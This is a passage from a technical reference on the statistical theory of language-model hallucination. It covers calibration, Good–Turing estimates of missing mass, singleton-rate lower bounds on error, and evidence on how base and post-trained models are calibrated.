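The derivative gives the direction of the improvement but not its size. The size follows from a further step, which is this reference's own derivation and not part of the 2025 paper. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best factor,

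s* = P(1 − Q) / (Q(1 − P))

and this factor changes the model's probability for Top from Q to exactly P. Putting s* back into the formula for the loss gives

L(p̂) − L(p̂_s*) = P · log(P/Q) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities P and Q. It is at least 2(P − Q)² = 2δ² by Pinsker's inequality. With prompts, the saving is at least this large because the logarithm is concave. A model with a calibration gap of δ therefore has an expected loss at least 2δ² nats (natural-log units) above what rescaling could achieve.

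Suppose a model D memorises the people in its sample. For an unseen person, it answers "1 January" a third of the time and otherwise picks any of the 365 dates at random. Its probability for Top is about 0.80 and p's is about 0.70, so δ is about 0.1. The guaranteed reduction in loss from rescaling is 0.02 nats per question, and the coin-flip formula gives 0.028. The actual reduction is about 0.117, several times the guarantee, because rescaling has no effect on people in the sample and the whole gap comes from the other 30%.

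*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a similar result for classifiers with two labels. It considers how much a classifier's cross-entropy can be lowered by adjusting its outputs with a smooth function of limited size. The largest possible reduction is at least twice the square of the classifier's calibration error, by the paper's measure, and at most four times that error. A simple adjustment can therefore always improve a badly calibrated classifier, but adjustments of this kind can lower the cross-entropy of a well-calibrated one only slightly.

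### How strong the pressure is

A saving of 0.02 nats over a 500-token document is 0.00004 nats per token, too little to notice when comparing two loss curves. The first section's example of a low excess loss, 0.01 nats per token, is 250 times larger.

Kalai and Vempala give a more extreme example. They modify an arbitrary model so that it outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The modified model hallucinates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss is at most log 100 higher, or about 4.6 nats per document. For a 500-token document, that is about 0.009 nats per token.

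However, a small reduction in loss can be easy to achieve through training. The "yay" model could remove all 4.6 nats of excess loss by making one word less likely at the start of a document, and every training document would push it in that direction. A calibration gap that affects many texts in the same way can also be easy to correct, because a few hundred texts are enough to distinguish a frequency of 70% from one of 80%, and pretraining uses vastly more. The size of the reduction therefore matters less than whether the texts whose probabilities need correcting share a feature the model can detect.

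The argument is weaker for narrow topics. If one training document in a million is about an obscure person's birthday, a gap of 0.1 on those documents is guaranteed to raise the average loss by only 0.00000002 nats per document. Good calibration across all text also doesn't guarantee good calibration on each topic, because overconfidence about birthdays can cancel underconfidence about chemistry. Applying the theorem to birthdays alone requires δ to be small for birthdays. Training achieves this only if it corrects the model's confidence about obscure people along with its confidence about other things, or if the training data includes enough documents about obscure people to correct it separately.

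### Models that cannot rescale

Kalai and colleagues limit their conclusion to model classes powerful enough to approximate the rescaling. Błasiok and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary, using logistic regression, a simple classifier whose output must follow an S-shaped curve. In their example, points with label 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and points with label 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below −1, ½ between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. No S-shaped curve fits these three steps, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly miscalibrated. A constant prediction of ½ would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher. Minimising cross-entropy therefore does not always lead to calibration, even with unlimited data.

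Błasiok and colleagues argue that a few extra layers can represent a simple adjustment of a large neural network's outputs, so a well-trained network should already have made any adjustment that noticeably lowers its loss. They prove a version of this for an idealised training procedure that penalises complexity, and present its application to real networks as a heuristic.

A language model faces a further difficulty because the rescaling acts on whole responses, while the model produces one token at a time. Let h be the probability, given the text so far, that the finished response will be in Top. To rescale by s, the model has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by 1 + (s − 1)h, with h computed as if that token had been added, and then normalise. It therefore needs an estimate of h from the first token onward. For a birthday question, this amounts to estimating early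 on whether the model has memorised that person's birthday.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, study this problem for adjustments that depend on the meaning of an answer. They sort a model's answers into classes, such as "Paris" and "Rome", regardless of wording. They prove that, for any such classes, the model's confidence in its most likely class is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of that confidence would lower the loss. They also prove that a small circuit can make these adjustments token by token if it has access to the probability that the answer will end up in that class. The rescaling of Kalai and colleagues is the same type of adjustment with two classes, above the threshold and below it.

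The remaining step in the argument is Nakkiran and colleagues' assumption that pretraining makes every improvement that would be easy for the model to learn. They describe the theoretical support for this as partial. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that text generated by leading models of the time became steadily less predictable as it grew longer. A calibration procedure corrected this drift and also lowered the models' loss on real text, so training had missed that improvement. Those models were far smaller than current ones but had the same training objective.

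### The model that repeats its training data

The analysis so far concerns the expected loss under p. Training instead minimises the average loss on a sample, which can lead to the opposite result.

An unrestricted model minimises its loss on the training sample by giving each text a probability equal to its share of that sample. This is the error-free repeating model from the first section, so minimising cross-entropy on a finite sample doesn't force a model to hallucinate.

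The theorem still holds for this model, because its δ is large. Suppose the missing mass is 0.3, so the next text drawn from p has a 30% chance of being absent from the sample, and suppose the sample contains fewer texts than there are possible errors. Each sampled text then has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so Top is exactly the set of sampled texts. This set has probability 1 under the model and 0.7 under p, so δ is 0.3. The classifier wrongly rejects every valid text outside the sample, so 2 · err_iiv is also 0.3. These terms cancel, leaving a lower bound of −|V|/|E|, which is below the true error rate of zero.

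The rescaling argument fails here because it is applied to the loss on the training sample instead of the expected loss on the training distribution. On the training sample, the derivative is the difference between the model's probability for Top and the fraction of training texts in Top. Both are 1, so the derivative is zero and the model looks perfectly calibrated. An auditor who estimated δ from the training texts would make the same mistake. The estimate needs fresh draws from the training distribution, on which the repeating model has an infinite expected loss.

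Concluding that δ is small therefore requires a low expected loss, or at least one that rescaling can't improve. Two common practices make this more likely. Developers evaluate models on held-out text, which a model that only memorises predicts very poorly. They also often train large models in a single pass over the data. If each text is new to the model when training reaches it, its loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so each update follows, on average, the slope of the expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues cite single-pass training of language models as a case where one can reasonably ignore the difference between training loss and expected loss.

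They use the same idea to explain why earlier deep image classifiers were poorly calibrated, while recent ones tend to be well calibrated. The earlier networks trained on small datasets until they fitted every example. Recent networks train on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new images. If this explanation is right, a language model should have a large δ if it makes many passes over a small corpus, or if its corpus contains many copies of the same pages.

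LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, observed the effect of repeated passes over the training data in small models. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they first trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on half a million others. By about the fifth pass, the GPT-2 model they tracked gave the training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities, but it still underestimated the probability of new sentences.

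Even the models the researchers selected for low loss on held-out sentences underestimated the probability of new sentences, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of sentences they had deliberately corrupted. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average of log p̂(x) − log p(x) over texts from p equals −KL(p‖p̂), which is negative for any imperfect model. Underestimation does not by itself imply a large δ, since a model can underestimate nearly every true sentence and still give Top the right total probability. The result for corrupted sentences matters more here, because it shows that these models shifted probability from valid to ill-formed text even when their training data contained only valid text.

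### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Both the 2024 and the 2025 papers on the bound reprint them. The charts compare the model's probabilities for the answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were correct. The two agreed closely before post-training, but much less after reinforcement learning.

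If the agreement holds at every level and for all four options, then δ is small. The threshold for a four-option question is ⅓, and if options of every probability are right as often as they should be, so are the options above ⅓ taken together. But the theorem's bound is weakest in this setting, because the size ratio is at least ⅓. The model also chooses among four letters given in the question, whereas a model that hallucinates a birthday has to produce the answer itself, from hundreds of possibilities. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that the charts do not measure the generative calibration in their theorem.

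Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests, and reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. In most families, instruction tuning made calibration worse. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for every question, so their confidence no longer distinguished likely answers from unlikely ones. Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration was also worse on mathematics and expert science questions than on factual recall.

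If this collapse leaves a model putting all its probability on one option, and the model is right 70% of the time, then p̂(Top) is 1 and p(Top) is 0.7, so δ is 0.3. The theorem then gives no positive bound, although the model is wrong on 30% of questions. A loss of calibration after post-training therefore does not imply that the model makes fewer errors. Such a model resembles model B, which guesses one date with full confidence, rather than model C, which abstains.

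Reasoning models differed by provider rather than by size or architecture. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities collapsed too. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options at length, and their calibration was about as good as that of the corresponding base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the split, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training details.

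They also warn that ECE can be low even when a model's confidence is uninformative. If a model's confidence is always 0.7 and it is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious fault for a user who wants to know which answers to trust, but it does not affect the lower bound, which requires only that δ be small.

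### Calibration over meanings

For open-ended questions, hallucination depends on the probability of a claim, summed over all the ways of wording it, so calibration on individual tokens is not enough. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produce gibberish.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured this in more than 650 experiments with models from four families, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 responses and grouped those with the same meaning. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and counted the model as accurate if that group had the right answer. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, one of which was chosen to be hard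 for OpenAI's models.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The smallest models, with under a billion parameters, were less accurate than the largest but about as well calibrated. This fits the local condition in the rescaling argument, since a weak model can still be well calibrated.

Base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. They were underconfident, in that the most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that calibration would fail here, because a model cannot determine its answer before working out the solution, and so cannot make the adjustment that would calibrate it. To test this, they trained small add-ons to base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question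 alone. Models whose answer distributions could be predicted well this way were also better calibrated.

These results are closer to the setting of the theorem than multiple-choice tests are, but they still do not measure δ. They cover only the model's most common answer, while δ depends on every answer above the threshold, so the measured gap can be very different from δ. Suppose that for each unseen person, a model assigns a probability of 5% to each of 20 arbitrary dates. Its confidence is 5% and its accuracy is 1 in 365, a difference of less than five percentage points. But all 20 probabilities exceed the threshold of 1/364, so for these people p̂(Top) is 1, p(Top) is 20/365, and δ is about 0.95.

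A sample of 50 responses also contains little information about answers near the threshold, since an answer with probability 1/364 has only about a 13% chance of appearing. The rescaling argument rules out the model with 20 favourites, because its excess loss would be at least 1.8 nats per question. For rarely mentioned facts, the support for a small δ therefore comes more from that argument than from direct measurement.

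### Post-training with and without cross-entropy

If cross-entropy training produces calibration, the effect of post-training should depend on the method. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy on example dialogues were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further with direct preference optimisation, was clearly miscalibrated. That method uses pairs of better and worse answers and does not minimise cross-entropy. Across their experiments, post-trained models were typically overconfident.

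Fine-tuning with cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning generally weakened calibration, and that longer training made it worse in almost all cases. It attributed the damage to the small tuning datasets. Updating only a small set of added parameters, which limits how far the model can move from its pretrained state, did much less harm. These results are what one would expect if repeated passes over a small dataset widen the gap between the training loss and the expected loss.

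The two most recent studies seem to disagree about how well calibrated post-trained models are. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of these models were miscalibrated over the meanings of their answers, and that step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration in base models. Müller and colleagues examined 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions and found that agreement between a model's repeated answers was well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even after several steps of reasoning.

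Their methods differ enough to account for at least part of this. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues presented each option separately and measured how consistently the model judged it correct or incorrect, which is easier than producing an answer from an unlimited range. They also summarised calibration partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even if the model is overconfident by the same amount at every level and could therefore have a large δ.

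## Facts that follow no pattern and the singleton rate

When δ and the size ratio are both small, Theorem 1 reduces to err ≥ 2 · err_iiv. Nobody knows how large err_iiv is for text in general, but one can estimate it for facts that follow no pattern by counting how many appear exactly once in the training data.

### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow a rule, from arbitrary facts, which do not. For example, it is a systematic fact that 572 is less than 120,523, because anyone who can compare numbers can check it without having seen it before. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If no training text mentions her lunch, a model cannot infer what she ate from other text. Birthdays are also arbitrary facts.

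Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts. Models do make such errors, but they must have another cause, and many people would call them mistakes of reasoning or arithmetic rather than hallucinations.

In learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this difference. It is the size of the largest set of items that a family of rules can label in every possible way. If each of M statements gives a birthday for a different person, then for any subset of the statements, some assignment of birthdays makes that subset true and the rest false, so the VC dimension is at least M. It is no larger, because any larger set would include two dates for the same person, which can't both be right. The number of examples a learner needs therefore grows with the number of people, whereas comparing numbers takes one rule, however many pairs there are.

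### Estimating what the sample has missed

A model can memorise the arbitrary facts in its training sample, so the unavoidable errors concern facts outside the sample. The missing mass, M, is the probability that the next example from the training distribution is a fact absent from the sample. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple method for estimating M from the sample alone, which he credited to Alan Turing.

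Suppose ten training examples each state one person's birthday, and the people are, in order:

Ada, Ben, Ada, Cal, Ada, Dee, Ben, Eve, Ada, Fay

Ada appears four times, Ben twice, and Cal, Dee, Eve and Fay once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size, so here it is 4/10 = 0.4.

This works because each example can be compared with the other nine. If none of them mentions the same person, the example would have been new to someone who had seen only those nine. This is true of four of the ten examples, so about 40% of draws are new to someone who has seen nine. Seeing a tenth example changes this only slightly.

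Suppose that Ada accounts for 35% of the training distribution, Ben for 20%, and nine other people for 5% each. Five of those nine are absent from the sample, so the true missing mass is 0.25. The estimate of 0.4 is off by 0.15, and an error of that size is expected with ten examples.

Its average over many samples is much closer. A fact with probability q stays out of N draws with probability (1 − q)^N and appears exactly once with probability Nq(1 − q)^(N−1). Adding up over all facts gives

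average missing mass = Σ q(1 − q)^N

average estimate = Σ q(1 − q)^(N−1)

In the example these are 0.296 and 0.318. For any distribution, the average estimate is at least the average missing mass and at most 1/N above it.

### How reliable the estimate is

A guarantee for a single sample needs more than agreement on average. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, gave the first such guarantee in 2000, and David McAllester and Luis Ortiz sharpened the analysis in 2003. Kalai and colleagues combine their results as follows. For any distribution, with probability at least 1 − γ,

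| M − GT | ≤ 1/N + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / N )

where GT is the Good–Turing estimate. The 1/N covers the difference between the two averages. The other term covers how far M and GT can each stray from their own averages. GT can't stray far because replacing one example changes the number of singletons by at most two, so no single draw matters much.

At 99% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.06 for ten thousand examples and 0.006 for a million. The usual error is several times smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/N, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.008 for ten thousand examples. It also proves that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 1/(4N), so there is little room for improvement.

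These are absolute errors. An error of 0.006 hardly matters when the missing mass is 0.2, but it makes 0.0001 indistinguishable from 0.001. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution, and that Good–Turing has one only under assumptions about the distribution. The singleton rate is therefore more informative about types of fact that models often get wrong than about rare errors.

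### The Arbitrary Facts model

Kalai and colleagues define a setting in which this estimate gives a lower bound on errors. Each prompt c has a fixed frequency μ(c), a fixed set R_c of possible answers, and a fixed probability α_c of being answered. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from R_c and independently of every other prompt. The training distribution gives the correct answer with probability α_c and otherwise gives "I don't know" (IDK).

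For birthdays, R_c contains 365 dates, one of them correct. The training data can now also include abstentions (IDK), which the earlier birthday example did not have. If half of the training examples about someone's birthday give the date and the other half are IDK, α_c is ½.

A prompt is a singleton if the sample answers it exactly once, ignoring IDKs. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples. Theorem 2 holds for any learning algorithm. With probability at least 99% over the random answers and the training sample,

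err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term 2/K is the size ratio k/K, with k = 2 because IDK counts as valid.

### Why the bound holds

The proof shows that 2 · err_iiv is at least about M, and that M is close to sr. Theorem 1 then turns this into a bound on err.

The Good–Turing guarantee doesn't cover abstentions, so Kalai and colleagues treat all the IDKs in the sample as one repeated item. This changes the number of singletons by at most one, and it affects the missing mass only if the sample contains no IDKs, which is unlikely unless IDKs are rare. The same guarantee therefore holds for sr as for GT, with slightly larger constants.

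For each prompt c that the sample never answers, let w_c = μ(c) · α_c be the probability that the next training example answers it. These weights add up to M. Let e_c be the classifier's average error on c when right and wrong answers are equally common. The unanswered prompts then contribute at least Σ w_c · e_c to err_iiv.

As in the birthday example, we can treat the answer to c as drawn after training, so e_c averages ½. The sum therefore averages M/2, and 2 · err_iiv averages at least M.

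A model could still be lucky. Suppose one unseen person accounted for the whole missing mass, and the classifier accepted a single date for that person. With probability 1/365 that date would be right, and the classifier would make no error. Luck of this kind evens out when M is spread over many people, and Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For independent terms that each lie between 0 and w_c, the probability that the sum falls short of its average by t or more is at most

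exp( −2t² / Σ w_c² )

The guarantee is therefore strong if no unanswered prompt has a large weight. Prompts with large weights are unlikely to go unanswered, because a prompt with weight w is absent from all N draws with probability (1 − w)^N, which is at most e^(−wN). With a million examples and γ = 0.01, every unanswered prompt very likely has a weight below 0.00002. The sum of squares is then below 0.00002, and chance can lower 2 · err_iiv by only about 0.016.

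Combining the two parts gives, with probability at least 1 − γ,

2 · err_iiv ≥ sr − 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N

Substituting this into Theorem 1 and setting γ to 0.01 gives Theorem 2, since 6 ln(300N) is less than 35 + 6 ln N.

### A model that almost meets the bound

Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm whose error rate is close to the singleton rate. For prompts whose answers appear in the sample, it memorises the answer and matches the training distribution exactly, including its abstention rate. For other prompts, it abstains with the correct probability, 1 − α_c, and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random from R_c. Model A from the birthday world is the special case without abstentions.

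This model has δ = 0 at every threshold, not just at 1/K. It differs from p only on the unanswered prompts, where it spreads probability evenly over R_c. Either all of those answers exceed the threshold or none do, so their total is the same under the model and under p. If L is the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt, then with probability at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(L + 1) + 13/√N

The subtracted term accounts for lucky guesses. A lower bound that holds for all calibrated models can't exceed the error rate of any one of them, so Theorem 2 cannot be much improved when N is large. The upper bound applies only to this algorithm, and other models can have much higher error rates.

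The algorithm also shows how abstentions in the training data affect a calibrated model. Suppose 30% of prompts are about people whose birthdays the sample never gives, and α_c is ½ for everyone. The missing mass is then 0.15, so the model errs about half as often as it would without IDKs. But it abstains because the people who wrote the training text did, not because it lacks the answer, so it also outputs IDK half the time for people whose birthdays it has memorised.

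### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%

For birthdays, with a size ratio of 0.0055, sr = 0.2 and δ = 0, the two bounds are as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Finite-sample term | Lower bound for any model | Upper bound for the matching algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.189 | 0.200 |

At ten thousand examples, the lower bound is negative and therefore useless. It becomes positive at about 330,000 examples, and at a billion it is within about 0.01 of the upper bound.

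Much of the finite-sample term arises because the proof twice replaces a square root of logarithms with a larger logarithm to simplify the formula. Keeping the original quantities reduces the term from 0.118 to about 0.027 at a million examples, which raises the lower bound from 0.077 to about 0.167. At ten thousand examples, the term falls from 0.90 to about 0.25, which is still too large to give a positive lower bound.

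The rest is the price of 99% certainty. Averaging over training samples and answers removes nearly all of it, because 2 · err_iiv averages at least M, and the averages of M and sr differ by at most 1/N. On average, then,

err ≥ sr − 1/N − 2/K − δ

With ten thousand examples, an average singleton rate of 0.2 and δ = 0, the average error rate is at least 0.194. The negative entry in the table is therefore no reason to expect models trained on small samples to make fewer errors.

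Applying the theorem to birthdays alone requires setting N to the number of training examples about birthdays. A corpus of a trillion documents might contain only a few million such examples, and the finite-sample term depends on this smaller number.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result in their introduction by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a fair approximation for large samples and calibrated models, but the matching algorithm would err slightly less often, about 19.9% of the time, because some of its guesses are right.

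The summary also doesn't make clear what the 20% is a share of. The singleton rate divides by the number of training examples, not the number of different facts. Suppose 1,000 birthday statements cover 500 people, and 100 of these people appear once. Then 20% of the people are singletons, but sr is 0.1. The error rate also weights prompts by how often they occur, so a famous person counts more than an obscure one.

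Kalai and Vempala observe that in data following a power law, where a few items are very common and many are rare, a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset. The singleton rate, and the bound with it, can still fall as the dataset grows, because the rate is the number of facts seen once divided by the number of examples, not by the number of different facts. Suppose a million examples contain 100,000 different facts, the number of different facts grows with the square root of the number of examples, and half of them appear exactly once at every dataset size. The singleton rate is then 5% at a million examples but only 0.5% at a hundred million.

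Singletons matter only because their number indicates how many facts the sample has missed. The theorem does not imply that models hallucinate about the facts they have seen once, though the summary could also be read that way. The matching algorithm gets every singleton right because it has memorised them all.

### The theorem of 2024

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a bound of this kind for a model that generates documents without a prompt. They assume each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary piece of information that may be true or false. A random process determines which factoids are true and how often each appears in text, and then produces the training documents. Every true factoid has some chance of appearing, and false ones never appear.

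They make three assumptions about this process:

- Sparsity. True factoids are rare compared with false ones.
- Regular facts. Given the training data, every factoid absent from it is equally likely to be true.
- Regular probabilities. Given the training data, every factoid absent from it has the same expected frequency in text.

In a world that meets the regularity conditions, some facts can still be far more common than others. In one example, the true factoids are a random set in random order, and their frequencies follow a power law.

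Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − Mis − (3/γ) · (true/false) − √( 6 ln(6/γ) / N )

The monofact rate is the singleton rate without prompts, and Mis is the stricter measure of miscalibration described earlier. True/false is the ratio of true factoids to false ones. At 99% confidence, the factor 3/γ is 300 and the last term is about 6.2/√N.

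Like the later proof, this one picks the sample first and then draws the truth from the possibilities that remain, rather than the reverse. A calibrated model must give factoids outside the sample about as much probability as the training distribution does, which is the missing mass. That probability is split between hallucinations and true factoids. Sparsity and regularity ensure that very little goes to true ones, since each unseen factoid has the same small chance of being true. On average, the hallucination rate therefore falls below the missing mass minus the miscalibration by at most twice the ratio. Markov's inequality converts this bound on the average into a guarantee for a single case, which introduces the factor of 1/γ.

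That factor makes the bound useless for birthdays at 99% confidence. There are 364 false dates for every true one, so the ratio term is 300/364, or about 0.82, however large the sample. Birthdays also aren't perfectly regular, because once the sample gives Ada's birthday, no other date for her can be true. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by relaxing the regularity condition, which multiplies the ratio term by a constant. For birthdays, the constant is roughly the total number of people divided by the number absent from the sample. The bound works better for lunches. With a thousand dishes and a thousand restaurants, each meal has a million possible descriptions, and the ratio term is about 0.0003 before it is multiplied by the constant.

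Without the assumption of regular probabilities, the ratio term grows in proportion to N. *Innovation* notes that the bound then becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus, which might suggest that more data could eliminate hallucination. For a ratio like that of birthdays, a few hundred examples are enough. The same paper recovers a weaker bound that doesn't require the assumption or depend on N.

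Theorem 2 replaces the ratio term with 2/K, which is 0.0055 for birthdays. It also covers prompts and abstentions, and needs calibration at only one threshold. But it assumes that answers are uniformly random and independent across prompts, whereas the 2024 theorem allows some dependence. Theorem 2's finite-sample term is also larger, at 0.90 compared with 0.06 for ten thousand examples, though most of that difference comes from the simplification described above.

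Kalai and Vempala also give an algorithm that matches their bound. It divides a probability equal to the monofact rate evenly among the factoids it has not seen, and divides the rest evenly among those it has. This makes it nearly calibrated, and it never hallucinates more often than the monofact rate. They acknowledge that it is neither efficient nor a good language model, since it gives the most common fact in its sample the same probability as the rarest. The 2025 algorithm fixes both problems.

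### Article titles

The 2024 theorem also applies to each type of fact separately, with slightly lower confidence. Each type has its own monofact rate, so the theory predicts which types of hallucination a calibrated model cannot avoid.

Invented references were among the best-known hallucinations when Kalai and Vempala wrote. One court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting citations to cases a chatbot had made up. But published articles rarely appear only once on the web, because even an uncited paper is usually listed on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. Apart from very recent papers, few titles should be singletons, so the missing mass should be small.

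Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent article titles. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model has to store many other kinds of information in the same parameters. If they are right, looking titles up in a database should help, even if the database contains only the training data. They also imagine that half of all posts about who ate what and where might appear only once. A database built from the training data wouldn't help with those meals, because it would lack the same facts that the training data lacks.

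The conclusion follows from the theorem if titles do recur, but no counts are given to show how often they do. A low singleton rate also removes only one reason for errors, so a model may still make many. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. A dissertation from 2001 probably appears on several web pages, so the chatbots may have failed to learn or recall a title that was in their training data. But we don't know how often the title appeared in each training set, so we can't rule out that it appeared only once or not at all.

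### Copies, paraphrases and related facts

Both theorems assume that training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Web text violates this assumption, which can greatly change the singleton rate. For example, if a crawler collects every page in the ten-item sample twice, every person appears at least twice, so the singleton rate drops from 0.4 to zero while the missing mass stays at 0.25.

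Removing duplicates can cause the opposite error. If the developers keep one statement per person, six examples remain, all of them singletons, and the singleton rate is 1. This is much higher than the missing mass, which would be 5/11, or about 0.45, even if removing duplicates made all eleven people equally common in the distribution the model learns. In practice, developers remove copies of documents rather than repeated facts, so a fact stated on several different pages keeps most of its count and the distortion is smaller.

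Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why some facts would appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web: duplicates are removed, and public meeting notes and similar posts contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. They acknowledge that real data are not independent draws and that the world changes over time, but argue that a bound for an ideal, static world is enough to show that hallucination doesn't depend on such flaws. This is a good argument that the effect exists, but it gives less support to using a singleton rate counted in a real corpus to forecast a real model's error rate.

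The assumption that each fact has only one wording causes a similar problem. "Ada was born on 5 May" and "Ada's birthday is May 5th" state one fact twice, so that fact is not a singleton. Counting sentences would record two singletons and overstate the missing mass. The counts have to treat different wordings of the same fact as one item, as the model's probabilities do.

Facts can also be related to one another, which lets a model infer some of the facts in the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day, whose meals a model can predict without having read about each one. With many such people, the constant that measures irregularity becomes too large for the bound to be useful, and Kalai and Vempala expect models to hallucinate less. Similarly, if the training data identify two people as twins, a model can infer one's birthday from the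 other's.

The 99% guarantee can fail when people share an unknown fact. Suppose everyone absent from the sample has the same birthday, which the sample doesn't reveal, and the classifier accepts half of all dates. Its average error on these people is still ½, as with independent birthdays. But if it accepts the shared date, which happens about half the time, its error on all of them is only about ¼. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rule this out because it requires the birthdays to be independent.

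Most real facts are less predictable than arithmetic but more predictable than birthdays. Suppose that, given a person's name, one country of birth has 90% probability and the other 10% is spread thinly over many countries. A calibrated model that samples its answers names the likely country 90% of the time, and that country is correct for 90% of people, so the model is right about 81% of the time and wrong about 19%. If such people make up a missing mass of 0.2, they add about 0.04 to the model's error rate, whereas birthdays would add nearly 0.2.

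## Weak models, incomplete optimisation and hard computations

No learner can infer a birthday missing from its training sample, but chatbots also fail on questions that their training data very probably settle. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Theorem 1 covers these errors too, because err_iiv measures how often the classifier fails, whatever the reason.

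### The best classifier in a family

Much of learning theory assumes that some rule the learner can choose labels every example correctly. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and compares the learner's choice with the best rule available, however poor.

To apply this to language models, take every possible setting of the parameters of some type of model, and every threshold t between 0 and 1. Each combination gives a classifier that labels a response valid if the model's probability for it exceeds t. Call the set of all these classifiers G. The lowest IIV error that any of them can reach is

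opt(G) = min over g in G of Pr[ g mislabels an item drawn from D ]

The classifier in Theorem 1 is a member of G, with t = 1/K, so its error is at least opt(G). Therefore

err ≥ 2 · opt(G) − k/K − δ

opt(G) depends only on the type of model and the task, so training cannot lower it. It is at most ½, because a threshold of 1 rejects every test example and so misclassifies only the valid half.

Nobody can compute opt(G) for a large neural network, because that would mean searching every setting of the parameters. Finding one accurate model is enough to show that opt(G) is low. Showing that it is high requires a proof, because a better setting could exist no matter how many inaccurate models we find.

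### Multiple choice without a calibration term

Theorem 1 is weak when there are few wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove a better bound for questions with exactly one valid response, which rules out IDK. If every prompt has at least C choices, Theorem 3 states that

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

With four choices and opt(G) = 0.3, the error rate is at least 2 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. Theorem 1 would give a lower bound of 0.6 − 0.33 − δ = 0.27 − δ.

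Theorem 3 follows from Theorem 4, which concerns a single model. Write err_iiv(t) for the model's IIV error with a threshold of t instead of 1/K. For any model, some t satisfies

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · err_iiv(t)

The proof picks t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A response with model probability q then passes the threshold with probability q, which makes the classifier's average error easy to compute:

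1. Half of the test items are right answers. The random threshold rejects a right answer with probability 1 minus the model's probability for it, which is exactly the probability that the model answers that prompt wrongly. These items contribute err/2.
2. The other half are wrong answers, and the test draws each one with probability at most 1/(C − 1) given its prompt. A wrong answer passes with probability equal to the model's probability for it, so these items contribute at most err/(2(C − 1)).

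Adding the two gives an average IIV error of at most (err/2) · C/(C − 1), or equivalently

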